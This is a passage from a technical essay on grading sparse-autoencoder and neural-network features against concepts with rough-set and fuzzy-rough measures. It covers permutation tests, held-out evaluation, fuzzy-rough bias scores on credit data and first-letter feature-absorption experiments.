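| Fuzzy-rough sets | Degrees in the concept and what the feature cannot distinguish, in one number | Degrees and a measure of similarity | Same as the strict approximations |
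| Rough membership or a calibrated probe | Uncertainty about a fact | Activation levels, or a fitted probe | 0.909 if the feature fires, 0.005 if silent |
| Mutual information | Average reduction in uncertainty about a fact | Activation levels | 41% of the uncertainty removed |
| Belief and plausibility | What the feature cannot distinguish, as a range for the concept's frequency | A weight for each block | From 0 to 1 |

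## Statistical tests of the scores themselves

In Pawlak's table of six patients, flu has a dependency degree of 4/6. This is the lowest score any set of diagnoses could have produced, so it isn't good evidence that the symptoms reveal the disease. Four of the patients each have a combination of symptoms that nobody else has, so they count towards the dependency degree whatever their diagnoses are. Four cases of flu can fall among six patients in 15 ways. In eight of these, patients 2 and 5, who share their symptoms, get different diagnoses and the dependency degree is 4/6. In the other seven, they get the same diagnosis and it is 1.

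### Comparing a score with chance

Düntsch and Gediga (1997), in *Statistical evaluation of rough set dependency analysis*, proposed two tests based on this kind of comparison. In the first, the researcher shuffles the labels among the cases, which breaks any link between the blocks and the concept but keeps the blocks and the number of cases with the concept the same. The researcher then recalculates the dependency degree and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled tables that score at least as high as the real one, and by convention a value below 5% counts as better than chance. For the six patients, it is 100%. Düntsch and Gediga call a prediction "casual" if it may rest on only a few observations.

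The result is stronger for the invented table of eight inputs and four features. The concept label could be assigned to four of the eight inputs in 70 ways, and only two of these leave every block pure, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Each of the three reducts has the same p-value.

The second test shuffles only one attribute's column and counts how often the whole set of attributes still scores as high.

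| Reduct | p-value of the first feature | p-value of the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} | 0.018 | 0.125 |
| {*a*, *d*} | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| {*c*, *d*} | 0.036 | 0.036 |

All the reducts have the same dependency degree, but {*c*, *d*} is the only one in which both features do better than chance. The feature *b* fires on only one input, and a feature that fired on one input at random would pick the same one with probability 1/8.

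Düntsch and Gediga applied their tests to three data sets from published rough-set analyses. They argue that several of the original claims lack validity and so need to be modified, and that other results that may be significant were overlooked.

Both kinds of mistake are easy to make because a high or low dependency degree is a poor guide to statistical significance. Suppose half of 1,000 texts are lies, and a feature's top level contains 20 texts, all of them lies, while its other levels are large and mixed. The dependency degree is only 0.02, but fewer than two shuffles in a million would match it. The earlier feature with four levels of activation also has a dependency degree of 0.02, because of the 20 pure texts at its high level, yet about 39% of shuffles give a value at least as high. Only 63 of its 1,000 texts have the concept, so a small level often ends up with none of them by chance,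 and its texts then also add to the dependency degree. If the researcher counts only the texts settled as inside the concept, fewer than one shuffle in 10²⁵ matches the real feature. For a rare concept, it is therefore better to test the lower approximations of the concept and of its opposite separately.

Tolerant approximations make the problem worse. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.05 and a concept that covers 1% of texts, a feature that never fires has a dependency degree of 1, because it puts all the texts in one block and the 1% that have the concept count as tolerated exceptions. The feature that catches 500 of 1,000 rare cases with 50 false alarms also scores 1. Almost every shuffled version of it scores 1 too, so its p-value is about 1 even though the feature is clearly informative.

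*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar failure in physics. Researchers often accept a simplified model of a system if its variables predict their own future. A model that maps every state to zero meets this condition perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on all 129 when it was also required to preserve information about quantities chosen in advance. The equivalent for a feature would be to require the accepted blocks to contain a stated share of the concept.

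*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) points out that randomisation tests do not require a random sample, because their conclusions strictly concern only the possible rearrangements of the data at hand. It adds that deciding which properties of the data the rearrangements should keep is difficult. Suppose the lies come mostly from a debating forum and the honest texts mostly from an encyclopedia. A feature that responds to informal style would easily pass a test that shuffles labels across all the texts. Shuffling labels only among texts from the same source would prevent the feature from passing because of the difference in style between sources. If each source has only one kind of label, these shuffles change nothing and the p-value is 1. This is the right result, because that collection can't distinguish lying from informality.

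### Thousands of features

A researcher who tests all 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at the 5% level should expect about 1,638 to pass even if none is related to the concept. An unrelated feature can also fire only on examples of the concept by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are lies and each feature fires on three of the 1,000 at random. The chance that all three are lies is just under one in a thousand, so about 32 of the features would fire only on lies. Each would have perfect precision and an approximation accuracy above 0.

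One remedy is to shuffle the labels, score every feature against the same shuffled labels, and record the highest score. After many shuffles, the researcher accepts only features whose score on the real labels beats the highest shuffled score in at least 95% of the shuffles. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery at about 5%, as long as none of the features is related to the concept. If the researcher searched for a reduct, they have to repeat the whole search for each shuffle, because the search itself picks out combinations that score well by chance.

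Testing 32,768 features with 999 shuffles each means calculating nearly 33 million scores. *A Fast Randomisation Test for Rule Significance* (Düntsch and Gediga, 2010) reduces the computation with a sequential test, which stops shuffling once the evidence is clear enough for a conclusion.

Another remedy is to accept some false discoveries but limit their share. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to do this for an SAE on the small model Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 features, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Without using the labels, he built an artificial companion for each feature that had the same correlations with the other features. He then trained a classifier on the features and companions together, and scored each feature by the size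 of its weight minus the size of its companion's.

A useless feature is as likely to score below its companion as above it. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive scores belong to useless features. Enkhbayar set the cut-off so that this estimate was at most 10% of the number of features selected, and 129 of the 512 features passed.

Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, because a feature can fail when another one carries the same information, just as a useful feature can lie outside the core. The 10% is an average over repeated uses of the method, so this particular list could exceed it. It also depends on how well the companions imitate the real features, and he modelled the activations with a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for values that are mostly zero. The classifier's accuracy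 of 77.4% was measured on the sentences it was trained on, so it may be lower on new ones.

### Texts kept aside

A shuffle tests whether features and labels are linked in one collection. To find out whether the blocks would classify new texts correctly, a researcher needs held-out data, meaning texts that played no part in choosing the features, the cut-offs or the label. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend evaluating an explanation on data separate from the data used to produce it.

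The researcher uses the first set of texts to fix the levels and to label each block as inside the concept, outside it or undecided. The researcher then sorts the held-out texts into the same blocks and counts the exceptions in each, as well as the texts that fit no known block. This exposes scores that come only from fine blocks. For the 20 meaningless features that gave nearly every text its own block, only about one new text in a thousand would match a pattern from the first set.

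If all 20 held-out texts in a block have the concept, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 texts without a single exception. No sample can prove that a block is strictly pure, so a strict lower approximation describes only the collection, and any claim about other texts has to allow for some exceptions. Gediga and Düntsch (2014), in *Standard Errors of Indices in Rough Set Data Analysis*, derive confidence bounds for the dependency degree and approximation accuracy themselves, and a way to compare two sets of attributes on one sample.

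Larger blocks also help. Düntsch and Gediga (1998), in *Simple data filtering in rough set systems*, warn that fine-grained data can produce rules based on a few cases, with no evidence that they are more than luck. They strengthen such rules by merging attribute values. Suppose a feature's high level of 20 texts were cut into ten levels of two texts each. With 63 relevant texts in 1,000, a given pair would contain only relevant texts about once in 256 shuffles, so one such pair is weak evidence when there are many levels. A merged level of 20 relevant texts would almost never happen by chance. If the labels guided the merging, though, the result needs testing on held-out texts.

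*Positive region preserved random sampling* (2025) searches a random sample of a large table for a reduct, then uses a binomial test to check whether the reduct's quality is significantly above a required level. If it isn't, the method adds more cases to the sample and searches again.

Among several candidate sets of features, the largest always has the highest dependency degree or ties for it. In *Uncertainty measures of rough set prediction*, Düntsch and Gediga (1998) therefore find the measure of limited value for choosing between sets and propose criteria based on entropy (a measure of uncertainty) instead. These criteria reflect a preference for the model that gives the shortest overall description of the data.

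Even held-out tests measure only how well a feature matches a label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained SAEs on 60% of its data, matched features with concepts on another 20%, and kept the last 20% for experiments on the model. Its test for a match required the concept to be more than four times as common among a feature's activations as elsewhere in the data, and it rejected all 16 artificial features designed to be meaningless. The researchers then removed the contributions of features that had passed. Of those they could evaluate, only 45% affected predictions of their own concept more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. A match was therefore informative, but matched features often lacked this specific effect.

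### Does the score fall when the label gets worse?

A score can beat chance and still fail to distinguish a good label from one that is much too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for this and applied them to 18 measures. Both start with the correct label for a neuron. The missing-labels test removes that label from a random half of the inputs that have it, making it too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, making it too general. A useful score should fall in both tests.

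They ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every test. Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall.)

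The paper swaps the earlier definitions of "precision" and "recall", and what it calls "inverse AUC" is the AUC defined earlier. The following table keeps the earlier definitions. Its middle columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Score on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
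| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Precision never fell in the extra-labels test, because adding labels can't make a correct firing incorrect. The last row shows the effect of sampling. Correlation passes on all the inputs but fails when half the sample consists of the strongest activations, a sampling method used in several well-known evaluations of language models.

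Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. For a perfect feature whose concept covers a share π of inputs, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by only π/2. If the concept appears in one input in a thousand, as is often the case for SAE features, the drop is 0.0005, which is too small to count as a fall.

The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect measure would get 1 and random guessing about 0. Correlation did best, and they suggest that continuous measures had an advantage because reducing activations to on or off loses information. Recall came close to F1 despite failing the missing-labels test, so a measure that fails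 a test can still be useful for some purposes. Passing is not enough either, since cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues also caution that output neurons may differ from those inside a model.

### Rough-set scores in the same tests

Oikarinen and colleagues did not test any rough-set measure, but the results are easy to calculate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 texts have the concept, and a feature fires on exactly those 1,000. Its strict approximation accuracy is 1. Removing half the labels makes the firing block mixed, so the lower approximation is empty and accuracy falls to 0. Adding 1,000 labels at random instead leaves the firing block pure but makes the silent block mixed, so accuracy falls to 1,000/100,000, or 0.01. Strict accuracy therefore passes both tests by a wide margin.

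However, when an on/off feature makes both kinds of error, strict accuracy is 0 before and after either change, so the score fails both tests. More generally, the result depends on which of Pawlak's classes the concept belongs to, as long as the blocks are large enough for the random changes to reach them.

| Concept with respect to the features | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | falls | falls |
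| Roughly definable | falls | falls |
| Externally indefinable | falls | no change |
| Internally indefinable | stays at 0 | stays at 0 |
| Totally indefinable | stays at 0 | stays at 0 |

The feature with four levels of activation illustrates the third row. Removing half the labels lowers its accuracy from 0.02 to 0, because some texts in the high level are then unlabeled. Adding labels has no effect, since the upper approximation already includes every text. Separating strongly negative activations from the silent level made the concept roughly definable, and extra labels would then lower the accuracy from 0.14 to 0.02.

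Tolerance raises the imperfect feature's score above 0, but it can also keep accuracy from falling when random labels are added. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.05, the perfect feature again has an accuracy of 1. After the researcher adds 1,000 random labels, about 1% of the silent texts are labeled with the concept. Because this is below 5%, the silent block still counts as outside the concept and accuracy stays at 1. Accuracy falls only after the researcher adds more than 4,950 labels, when the label covers almost six times as many texts as the feature fires on. With these thresholds, a perfect feature can pass the extra-labels test only if its concept covers more than about 4.8% of inputs.

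An obvious fix is to lower the second threshold, for instance to a tenth of the concept's frequency, which here is 0.001. Thresholds derived from the losses assigned to errors may be that low anyway. The table below compares this fix with two measures that don't use thresholds on the blocks. The imperfect feature is the one that catches 500 of the 1,000 rare cases with 50 false alarms. Each cell gives the score with the original labels, then with labels missing, then with extra labels.

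| Score | Perfect feature | Imperfect feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 1, 0, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tolerant accuracy, thresholds 0.75 and 0.05 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Tolerant accuracy, thresholds 0.75 and 0.001 | 1, 0, 0.01 | 0.0055, 0, 0.0055 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 1, 0.78, 0.43 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.19 |
| Best IoU of any union of blocks | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.48, 0.31, 0.24 |

The lower threshold fixes the score for the perfect feature but not for the imperfect one, whose silent block is already undecided before any labels are added. Judging the silent block by its share of all texts with the concept has the same effect. If the limit is 10%, the imperfect feature's silent block exceeds it from the start, because it contains half of those texts. Any score that depends only on which side of a threshold each block falls will stay the same unless a block crosses the threshold.

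The last two measures pass for both features. One is mutual information as a share of the initial uncertainty, computed from the rough memberships. The other is the score of the best detector that treats all texts in a block alike. For a single on/off feature, this score usually equals the ordinary IoU, but with several levels it uses more of the information. For the four-level feature, it falls from 0.64 to about 0.37 with missing labels and 0.34 with extra ones. Either measure could accompany the rough-set regions, which would still show where the errors are. Both still need the same shuffles and held-out texts, because small blocks inflate them too.

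## Earlier uses of rough sets on neural networks and on biased data

Researchers have combined rough sets with neural networks since the 1990s, but mostly to build networks rather than to work out what a trained network represents. In 1998, Mohua Banerjee, Sushmita Mitra and Sankar Pal used rules extracted with rough sets to set the size and starting weights of a small classifier. Ganivada, Ray and Pal (2013), in *Fuzzy rough sets, and a granular neural network for unsupervised feature selection*, set starting weights in a similar way to find the useful columns of a dataset. They grouped similar cases, calculated how far each column determines the groups (its dependency degree), and used these degrees as the starting weights. Training then changed the weights that lead to the output, and they ranked the columns by the final weights. The network did significantly better than related methods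 in 28 of 40 comparisons.

A weight in such a network has a rough-set meaning only until training changes it. A language model's weights come entirely from training, so grading its features works in the other direction, starting with the trained network's activations and building a table of blocks from them.

### A flow graph of an image classifier

*Readable Twins of Unreadable Models* (Pancerz, Kulicki and colleagues, 2025) builds a "twin" of a neural network, a graph that people can inspect in place of the network. The example network is small, with about 81,000 weights in four layers, and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The procedure for building the twin has six steps.

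1. They train and test the network in the usual way.
2. They compute each layer's activations on 48,000 training images and cluster them, so that similar activations share a cluster.
3. They enter the cluster numbers in a table with one row per image and one column per layer. For a layer with four filters (small pattern detectors), the entry is a combination of four cluster numbers. The last column holds the image's label.
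4. They turn the table into a rough set flow graph. Each value in a column becomes a node, and edges join the nodes of neighbouring columns that have images in common.
5. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best, searches for the paths with the strongest edges.
6. They draw these paths, with histograms of how many images of each digit fall in each cluster.

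A node is therefore a block, the set of images that fall into the same combination of clusters at one layer. The clustering does not use the labels, so nobody can adjust the blocks to fit a concept. But the blocks may be small. Four filters with ten clusters each, for example, would allow 10,000 combinations for 48,000 images.

Every edge has three coefficients. Suppose a node contains 4,000 images, 3,600 of them 7s, and the whole collection has 48,000 images, 4,800 of them 7s. The edge from this node to the label "7" has a certainty of 3,600/4,000, or 0.9, a covering of 3,600/4,800, or 0.75, and a strength of 3,600/48,000, or 0.075. Certainty is the node's rough membership in "7". If we treat the node as a detector of 7s, certainty is its precision and covering is its recall. Pancerz and colleagues rank edges by "confidence", the harmonic mean of certainty and covering, which is 0.82 here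 and is the same as F1 for any edge that leads to a label.

The method uses the table and the coefficients from rough set theory but ranks paths by an ordinary overlap score. It doesn't compute a lower approximation or a boundary, though both are easy to read off the graph. A node lies in the lower approximation of "7" if its edge to "7" has a certainty of 1, and in the upper approximation if it has any edge to "7".

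The paths need more caution than the edges. Suppose a node N contains 100 images, 50 from node A and 50 from node B, and half of the 100 are 3s and half are 8s. If A has no other images and there are no other 3s or 8s, the edge from A to N and the edge from N to "3" both have a confidence of 0.67. The path from A through N to "3" then gets the same score as the path from A through N to "8". But all of A's images might be 8s, and then no image would follow the path to "3". Counting the table rows that match a whole path would prevent this error.

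Pancerz and colleagues did not test the nodes against human concepts. The histograms compare clusters with the ten digits the network learned to recognise, and nobody labelled the images for loops, crossbars or slanted strokes. They also don't report how often the graph gives the same answer as the network. They plan to add hierarchies of concepts and descriptions in natural language, which would need tests against human concepts. So far, the work shows that one can build a table of blocks from real activations, at least in a small network.

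### Image regions and text embeddings

*REPROT* (Bello, Nápoles and colleagues, 2024) also uses reducts, to explain which parts of an image a network responds to. It divides the image into regions and looks for the smallest set from which a model still detects an object, called a local reduct. Because 20 regions allow over a million combinations, it examines only a neighbourhood of altered versions of the image. One photograph had several reducts for "African elephant". Inception-v3 gave the whole photograph a score of 0.67 and was more confident when given only the regions in one of the reducts.

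The models were also more confident on these reducts than on the regions ranked highest by LIME, a common explanation method. They sometimes missed the object in LIME's regions. The comparison favours the reducts because the method selects them for being sufficient, while LIME estimates how much each region contributes. Both methods pick out regions of the input, so the result doesn't show which internal features represent an elephant.

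*Fuzzy-Rough Nearest Neighbour Approaches for Emotion Detection in Tweets* (Kaminska, Cornelis and Hoste, 2021) applies rough sets to text, which brings it closer to language models. It computes fuzzy-rough approximations from embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. People had rated the tweets from 0 to 3 for the intensity of anger, joy, sadness or fear, and the data used to build the classifier contained roughly 2,000 to 2,600 tweets for each emotion.

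The classifier calculates a tweet's lower and upper degrees for each rating and picks the rating with the highest sum of the two. Kaminska and colleagues used ordered weights instead of the strict minimum and maximum, and considered only a tweet's nearest neighbours (between 5 and 23). This restriction keeps large numbers of unrelated texts from inflating a softened lower degree.

Results depended heavily on the embedding. In cross-validation, the correlation between predicted and human ratings was between 0.60 and 0.71 with a model already trained to recognise emotions in tweets, and between 0.44 and 0.54 with the general model BERT. A combination of several embeddings reached 0.654 on the competition's test data and ranked second on the leaderboard. *Fuzzy rough nearest neighbour methods for detecting emotions, hate speech and irony* (2023) extends the approach and reports accuracy similar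 to deep learning methods.

So the approximations work for classifying text, but their values are much less useful as grades. The average of a tweet's lower and upper degrees was between about 0.4 and 0.6 for every rating, and Kaminska and colleagues suspect that the high dimension of the embeddings is responsible. This could happen if, for example, a tweet has a similarity of 0.95 to its nearest angry neighbour and 0.94 to its nearest calm one. With the strict formulas, its lower degree for "angry" is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 and its upper degree is 0.95, which average 0.505. For "calm" the average is 0.495. The averages rank the two emotions correctly, but the lower degree of 0.06 reflects how crowded the embeddings are more than how angry the tweet is.

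They dealt with this by subtracting 0.5 from the scores and multiplying the differences by a factor of more than 20, tuned on the labelled tweets. This improved the predictions, but it also means the final numbers have no fixed scale, so one could not tell from a lower degree of 0.3 for one concept and 0.6 for another which concept the model represents better.

### Measuring bias by removing an attribute

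The closest precedent for grading a safety-relevant concept comes from fairness research and uses tables of people instead of activations. In *A fuzzy-rough uncertainty measure to discover bias encoded explicitly or implicitly*, Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri (2021) start from the idea that protected attributes, such as gender, should not play a leading role in a decision. If the decisions are fair, removing such an attribute from the table should leave the boundary region largely unchanged. They test this on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 attributes and classifies each as a good or bad risk.

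They define the similarity of two applicants as *e*^(−0.5*d*), where *d* adds up their differences. An attribute with categories adds 1 if the applicants differ. A numerical attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adds the size of the gap. With two classes and no doubtful labels, their formulas simplify: an applicant's degree *b*(*x*) in the boundary is the similarity to the nearest applicant of the opposite class. Removing an attribute can only bring applicants closer together, and the score is

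bias = √(sum of (increase in *b*(*x*))²) / √(sum of *b*(*x*)²)

Gender scored 0.224 and age 0.107. The status of the applicant's checking account scored highest, at 0.39, and having a telephone scored 0.22, about the same as gender. The score reflects how much an attribute helps separate good risks from bad ones. Whether that amounts to bias depends on a prior judgement about which attributes should matter.

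The bias score is a fuzzy-set measure similar to the significance score for features, which also compares a table with and without one column. But the bias score divides by the size of the original boundary. In an ordinary table of blocks, it would equal the square root of the ratio of newly undecided cases to cases undecided before. Suppose removing a feature leaves 40 more texts undecided out of 1,000. If 160 were undecided before, the bias score is 0.5 and the significance is 0.048. If only ten were, the bias score is 2 and the significance is 0.040. If none were, the bias score is undefined. It is therefore unsuitable for comparing features across models when some models separate the concept better than others.

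The gap between gender and age may partly reflect how the table records them. If two applicants of opposite classes differ only in gender, removing gender raises their similarity from 0.61 to 1. If they differ only in age, by a quarter of the full range, removing age raises it from 0.88 to 1. Age, loan size and loan length, the three most finely graded attributes, all have scores among the five lowest. In *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) also conclude that measured bias can depend on whether an attribute is numerical or categorical. In a table of model features, an on/off feature could outscore a continuous one that carries as much information.

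Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri also varied the fuzzy operators. Two versions of "if … then" gave identical scores, and two others showed no change when the attribute was removed. This is largely because the classes are yes-or-no. The first two versions then both reduce to 1 minus the similarity, while the other two give every applicant a degree of 0 in the lower approximation, with or without the attribute. The identical scores are therefore weak evidence that the measure is robust.

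### Bias carried by other attributes

A lender that ignores ethnicity can still discriminate by neighbourhood, and removing ethnicity from its records might then change very little. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri therefore consider both the boundary and the protected attribute's strongest correlation with any other attribute.

| | Removal changes the boundary a lot | Removal changes it little |
|---|---|---|
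| Strong correlation | Explicit and implicit bias | Implicit bias |
| Weak correlation | Explicit bias | "Safe scenario" |

They let experts decide what counts as strong. In the credit data, age had its highest coefficients with time at the current residence (0.27) and time in the current job (0.17), and time in the job had one of the highest boundary scores, 0.36. They take this as evidence that age has part of its effect through employment. Removing pairs of attributes that included gender changed the boundary more than removing pairs that included age. They conclude that the division into explicit and implicit bias is too narrow, since an attribute can matter by itself and also be partly encoded in others.

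The same problem arises when a model has several features for deception. Removing one may change nothing because another takes its place, just as a duplicated feature drops out of the core. Checking correlations helps find only the substitutes that work on their own. Suppose two attributes are independent coin tosses, and the protected attribute is present when exactly one of them shows heads. The protected attribute is not correlated with either toss, but the two together determine it. Removing it from a table of blocks would therefore change nothing, and this case would count as safe under the table above.

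### Scale and comparison with ordinary scores

None of these studies comes close to the 16,384 or more features of a sparse autoencoder. The credit data has 20 columns, and the digit table has one column for each layer. The tweet embeddings have up to 2,304 dimensions, but the classifier reduces each pair of tweets to a single similarity. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri say that their algorithm is hard to apply beyond 30,000 cases. Comparing every pair among 100,000 texts takes about five billion comparisons, and repeating this after removing each of 16,384 features would take about 80 trillion. Grouping texts into blocks by fixed activation levels avoids the pairwise comparisons, since a computer can sort texts by their activation patterns, but it requires choosing cut-offs. Searching only for each text's nearest neighbours also avoids comparing every pair, but the result is approximate.

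Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri also compared their measure with established fairness scores, but the results are hard to interpret.

| Measure | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy-rough bias | 0.224 | 0.107 |
| Difference in favourable outcomes between groups | −0.135 | −0.202 |
| Ratio of favourable outcomes between groups | 0.834 | 0.752 |
| Consistency of outcomes for similar people, before and after removal | 0.746, 0.743 | 0.746, 0.746 |

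An unbiased result would be 0 in the first two rows and 1 in the others. The group comparisons show more bias by age (people under 25 against everyone else), while the fuzzy-rough measure shows more by gender. Consistency hardly changes when either attribute is removed. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri interpret this as a failure of the consistency score, but a classifier may have used other attributes in place of the removed one. Both rankings could be correct, because the group comparisons measure bias for an attribute by itself, while the fuzzy-rough measure depends on what the attribute adds to the other 19.

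Koutsoviti-Koumeri, Napoles Ruiz and Vanhoof (2026) found the same disagreement in *Quantifying Group Fairness with Fuzzy-Rough Sets in Pattern Classification Problems*. On Adult, another standard dataset, their group version of the measure showed more disparity between white and black people than between men and women, while the baseline measures showed the reverse. Real records can't be used to tell which result is right, because nobody knows how much bias they contain. The researchers also tested the new measure on three synthetic datasets, and it detected group bias there. A rough-set score for model features needs the same kind of test on concepts whose correct labels are known exactly, with F1 and the other usual scores computed on the same activations.

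## Controlled experiments with concepts that have exact labels

Concepts defined by spelling aren't vague. A token either starts with "s" or it doesn't, so a program can label a whole vocabulary without error. If a feature leaves some tokens undecided, the problem is in the feature or the model, not the labels.

### The first-letter task and feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced a first-letter task that is now often used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with "T", then a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked in each SAE for the feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. One or two features usually stood out for each letter, but no SAE did as well as the probes. SAEs with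 few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many tended to have the reverse.

One feature fired on most tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but not on the token "short". The probe classified this token correctly, and the model could spell it. A different feature, which fires on variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its vector pointed only slightly in the probe's direction for "s", about a fifth as much as the main feature's vector, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the model's activations. When Chanin and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model's preference for the right letter changed far more than when they did the same to any other feature. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the feature's vector along the probe's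 direction.

They call this feature absorption. A specific feature carries the direction of a more general one on some inputs, and the general feature does not activate on those inputs. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

The cause is the pressure to use few features. "Short" always starts with "s", so an SAE could fire two features for it, one for the word and one for the letter. But it can rebuild the activations equally well with just one feature whose vector includes both directions. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with known features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned one unit that fired when the general feature was present without the specific one, and another that fired for the specific one.

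In this toy model, the general unit fires on 20% of inputs and misses the 5% with the specific feature, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. The concept is externally indefinable, with a rough-set approximation accuracy of 0.20. Adding the specific unit to the table separates the missed inputs from the rest of the silent block, which makes every block pure and raises the accuracy to 1. Absorption of this kind makes one feature a poor detector, but the features together still determine whether each input has the concept.

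A feature can miss a token for reasons other than absorption, so counting misses is not enough to measure absorption. Zhang and colleagues used the version of the test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of evaluations for SAEs. A token counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions.

1. The probe identifies its first letter correctly.
2. None of the letter's main features fires on it.
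3. Another feature fires on it, has a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 to the probe's direction, and supplies at least 40% of the activation along that direction.

A letter may have several main features, such as one for capitals and one for lower case. The procedure adds a feature to the group only if doing so raises F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses a similar setup, counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. This threshold is low, since a feature with perfect precision would pass with recall just over 25%.

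### How closely letter features match their letters

Zhang and colleagues applied the task on a much larger scale. They took all 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space, and ran 36 SAEs on the activations from layer 12. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Half were older ReLU SAEs, in which each feature fires independently of the others, and half were Top-K SAEs, which keep only the *K* largest activations on each token. They chose features using 80% of the tokens and reported results on the other 20%.

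For each letter, they considered the features that fire on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. The letter's node is the set of tokens on which that feature fires. A node counted as matching its letter if at least 70% of the node's tokens started with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs met this threshold (9% for Top-K SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs). In 55% of pairs, the node held nearly all of the letter's tokens (a median recall of 0.97) and did not cover any other letter, but it was 2.7 times as large as the letter, which implies a precision of only about 0.36. No feature in any SAE fired on exactly the tokens of a letter. When they instead chose the feature with the best F1, the match rate was still 5%.

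The feature for "s" in one small Top-K SAE was among the better ones, with a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. It missed 682 test tokens. We can estimate the whole table for the roughly 33,790 test tokens from these figures, rounding to about the nearest ten.

| | Starts with "s" | Doesn't | Total | Rough membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 2,280 | 720 | 3,000 | 0.76 |
| Feature silent | 680 | 30,110 | 30,790 | 0.022 |
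| All tokens | 2,960 | 30,830 | 33,790 | 0.088 |

The F1 is 0.765 and the IoU is 0.62. Both blocks are mixed, so the strict accuracy and dependency degree are 0. With tolerant thresholds of 0.75 and 0.05, both blocks count as settled and the accuracy is 1, although the feature misses 23% of the tokens that start with "s". With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.001, neither block is settled and the accuracy is 0. The grade therefore depends on the thresholds even when the labels are exact. Mutual information gives a less extreme result, with the feature removing about 51% of the uncertainty about whether a token starts with "s".

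The errors of most letter features also followed a recognisable pattern. The node for "b" included tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and each node held 25% to 90% of the tokens with its letter in second but not first place, compared with 3% to 27% of those with it in neither. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs learned something close to "the letter near the start". Many of the false alarms would be correct firings for that wider concept, but no simple description fitted the nodes well. "Starts with the letter", "contains the letter" and two intermediate descriptions reached a typical F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65.

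They also had a language model write a rule for each node from 30 tokens inside it and 30 outside. The rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of their natural proportions, so an overly broad rule lost little. As an invented example, suppose a feature fires on 5% of the vocabulary, and a rule accepts 95% of those tokens and 8% of the others. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds, the rule's F1 is 0.94. On the whole vocabulary it is 0.55, because there are nineteen times as many tokens on which the feature doesn't fire as tokens on which it does. Rough membership depends on the sample's proportions in the same way.

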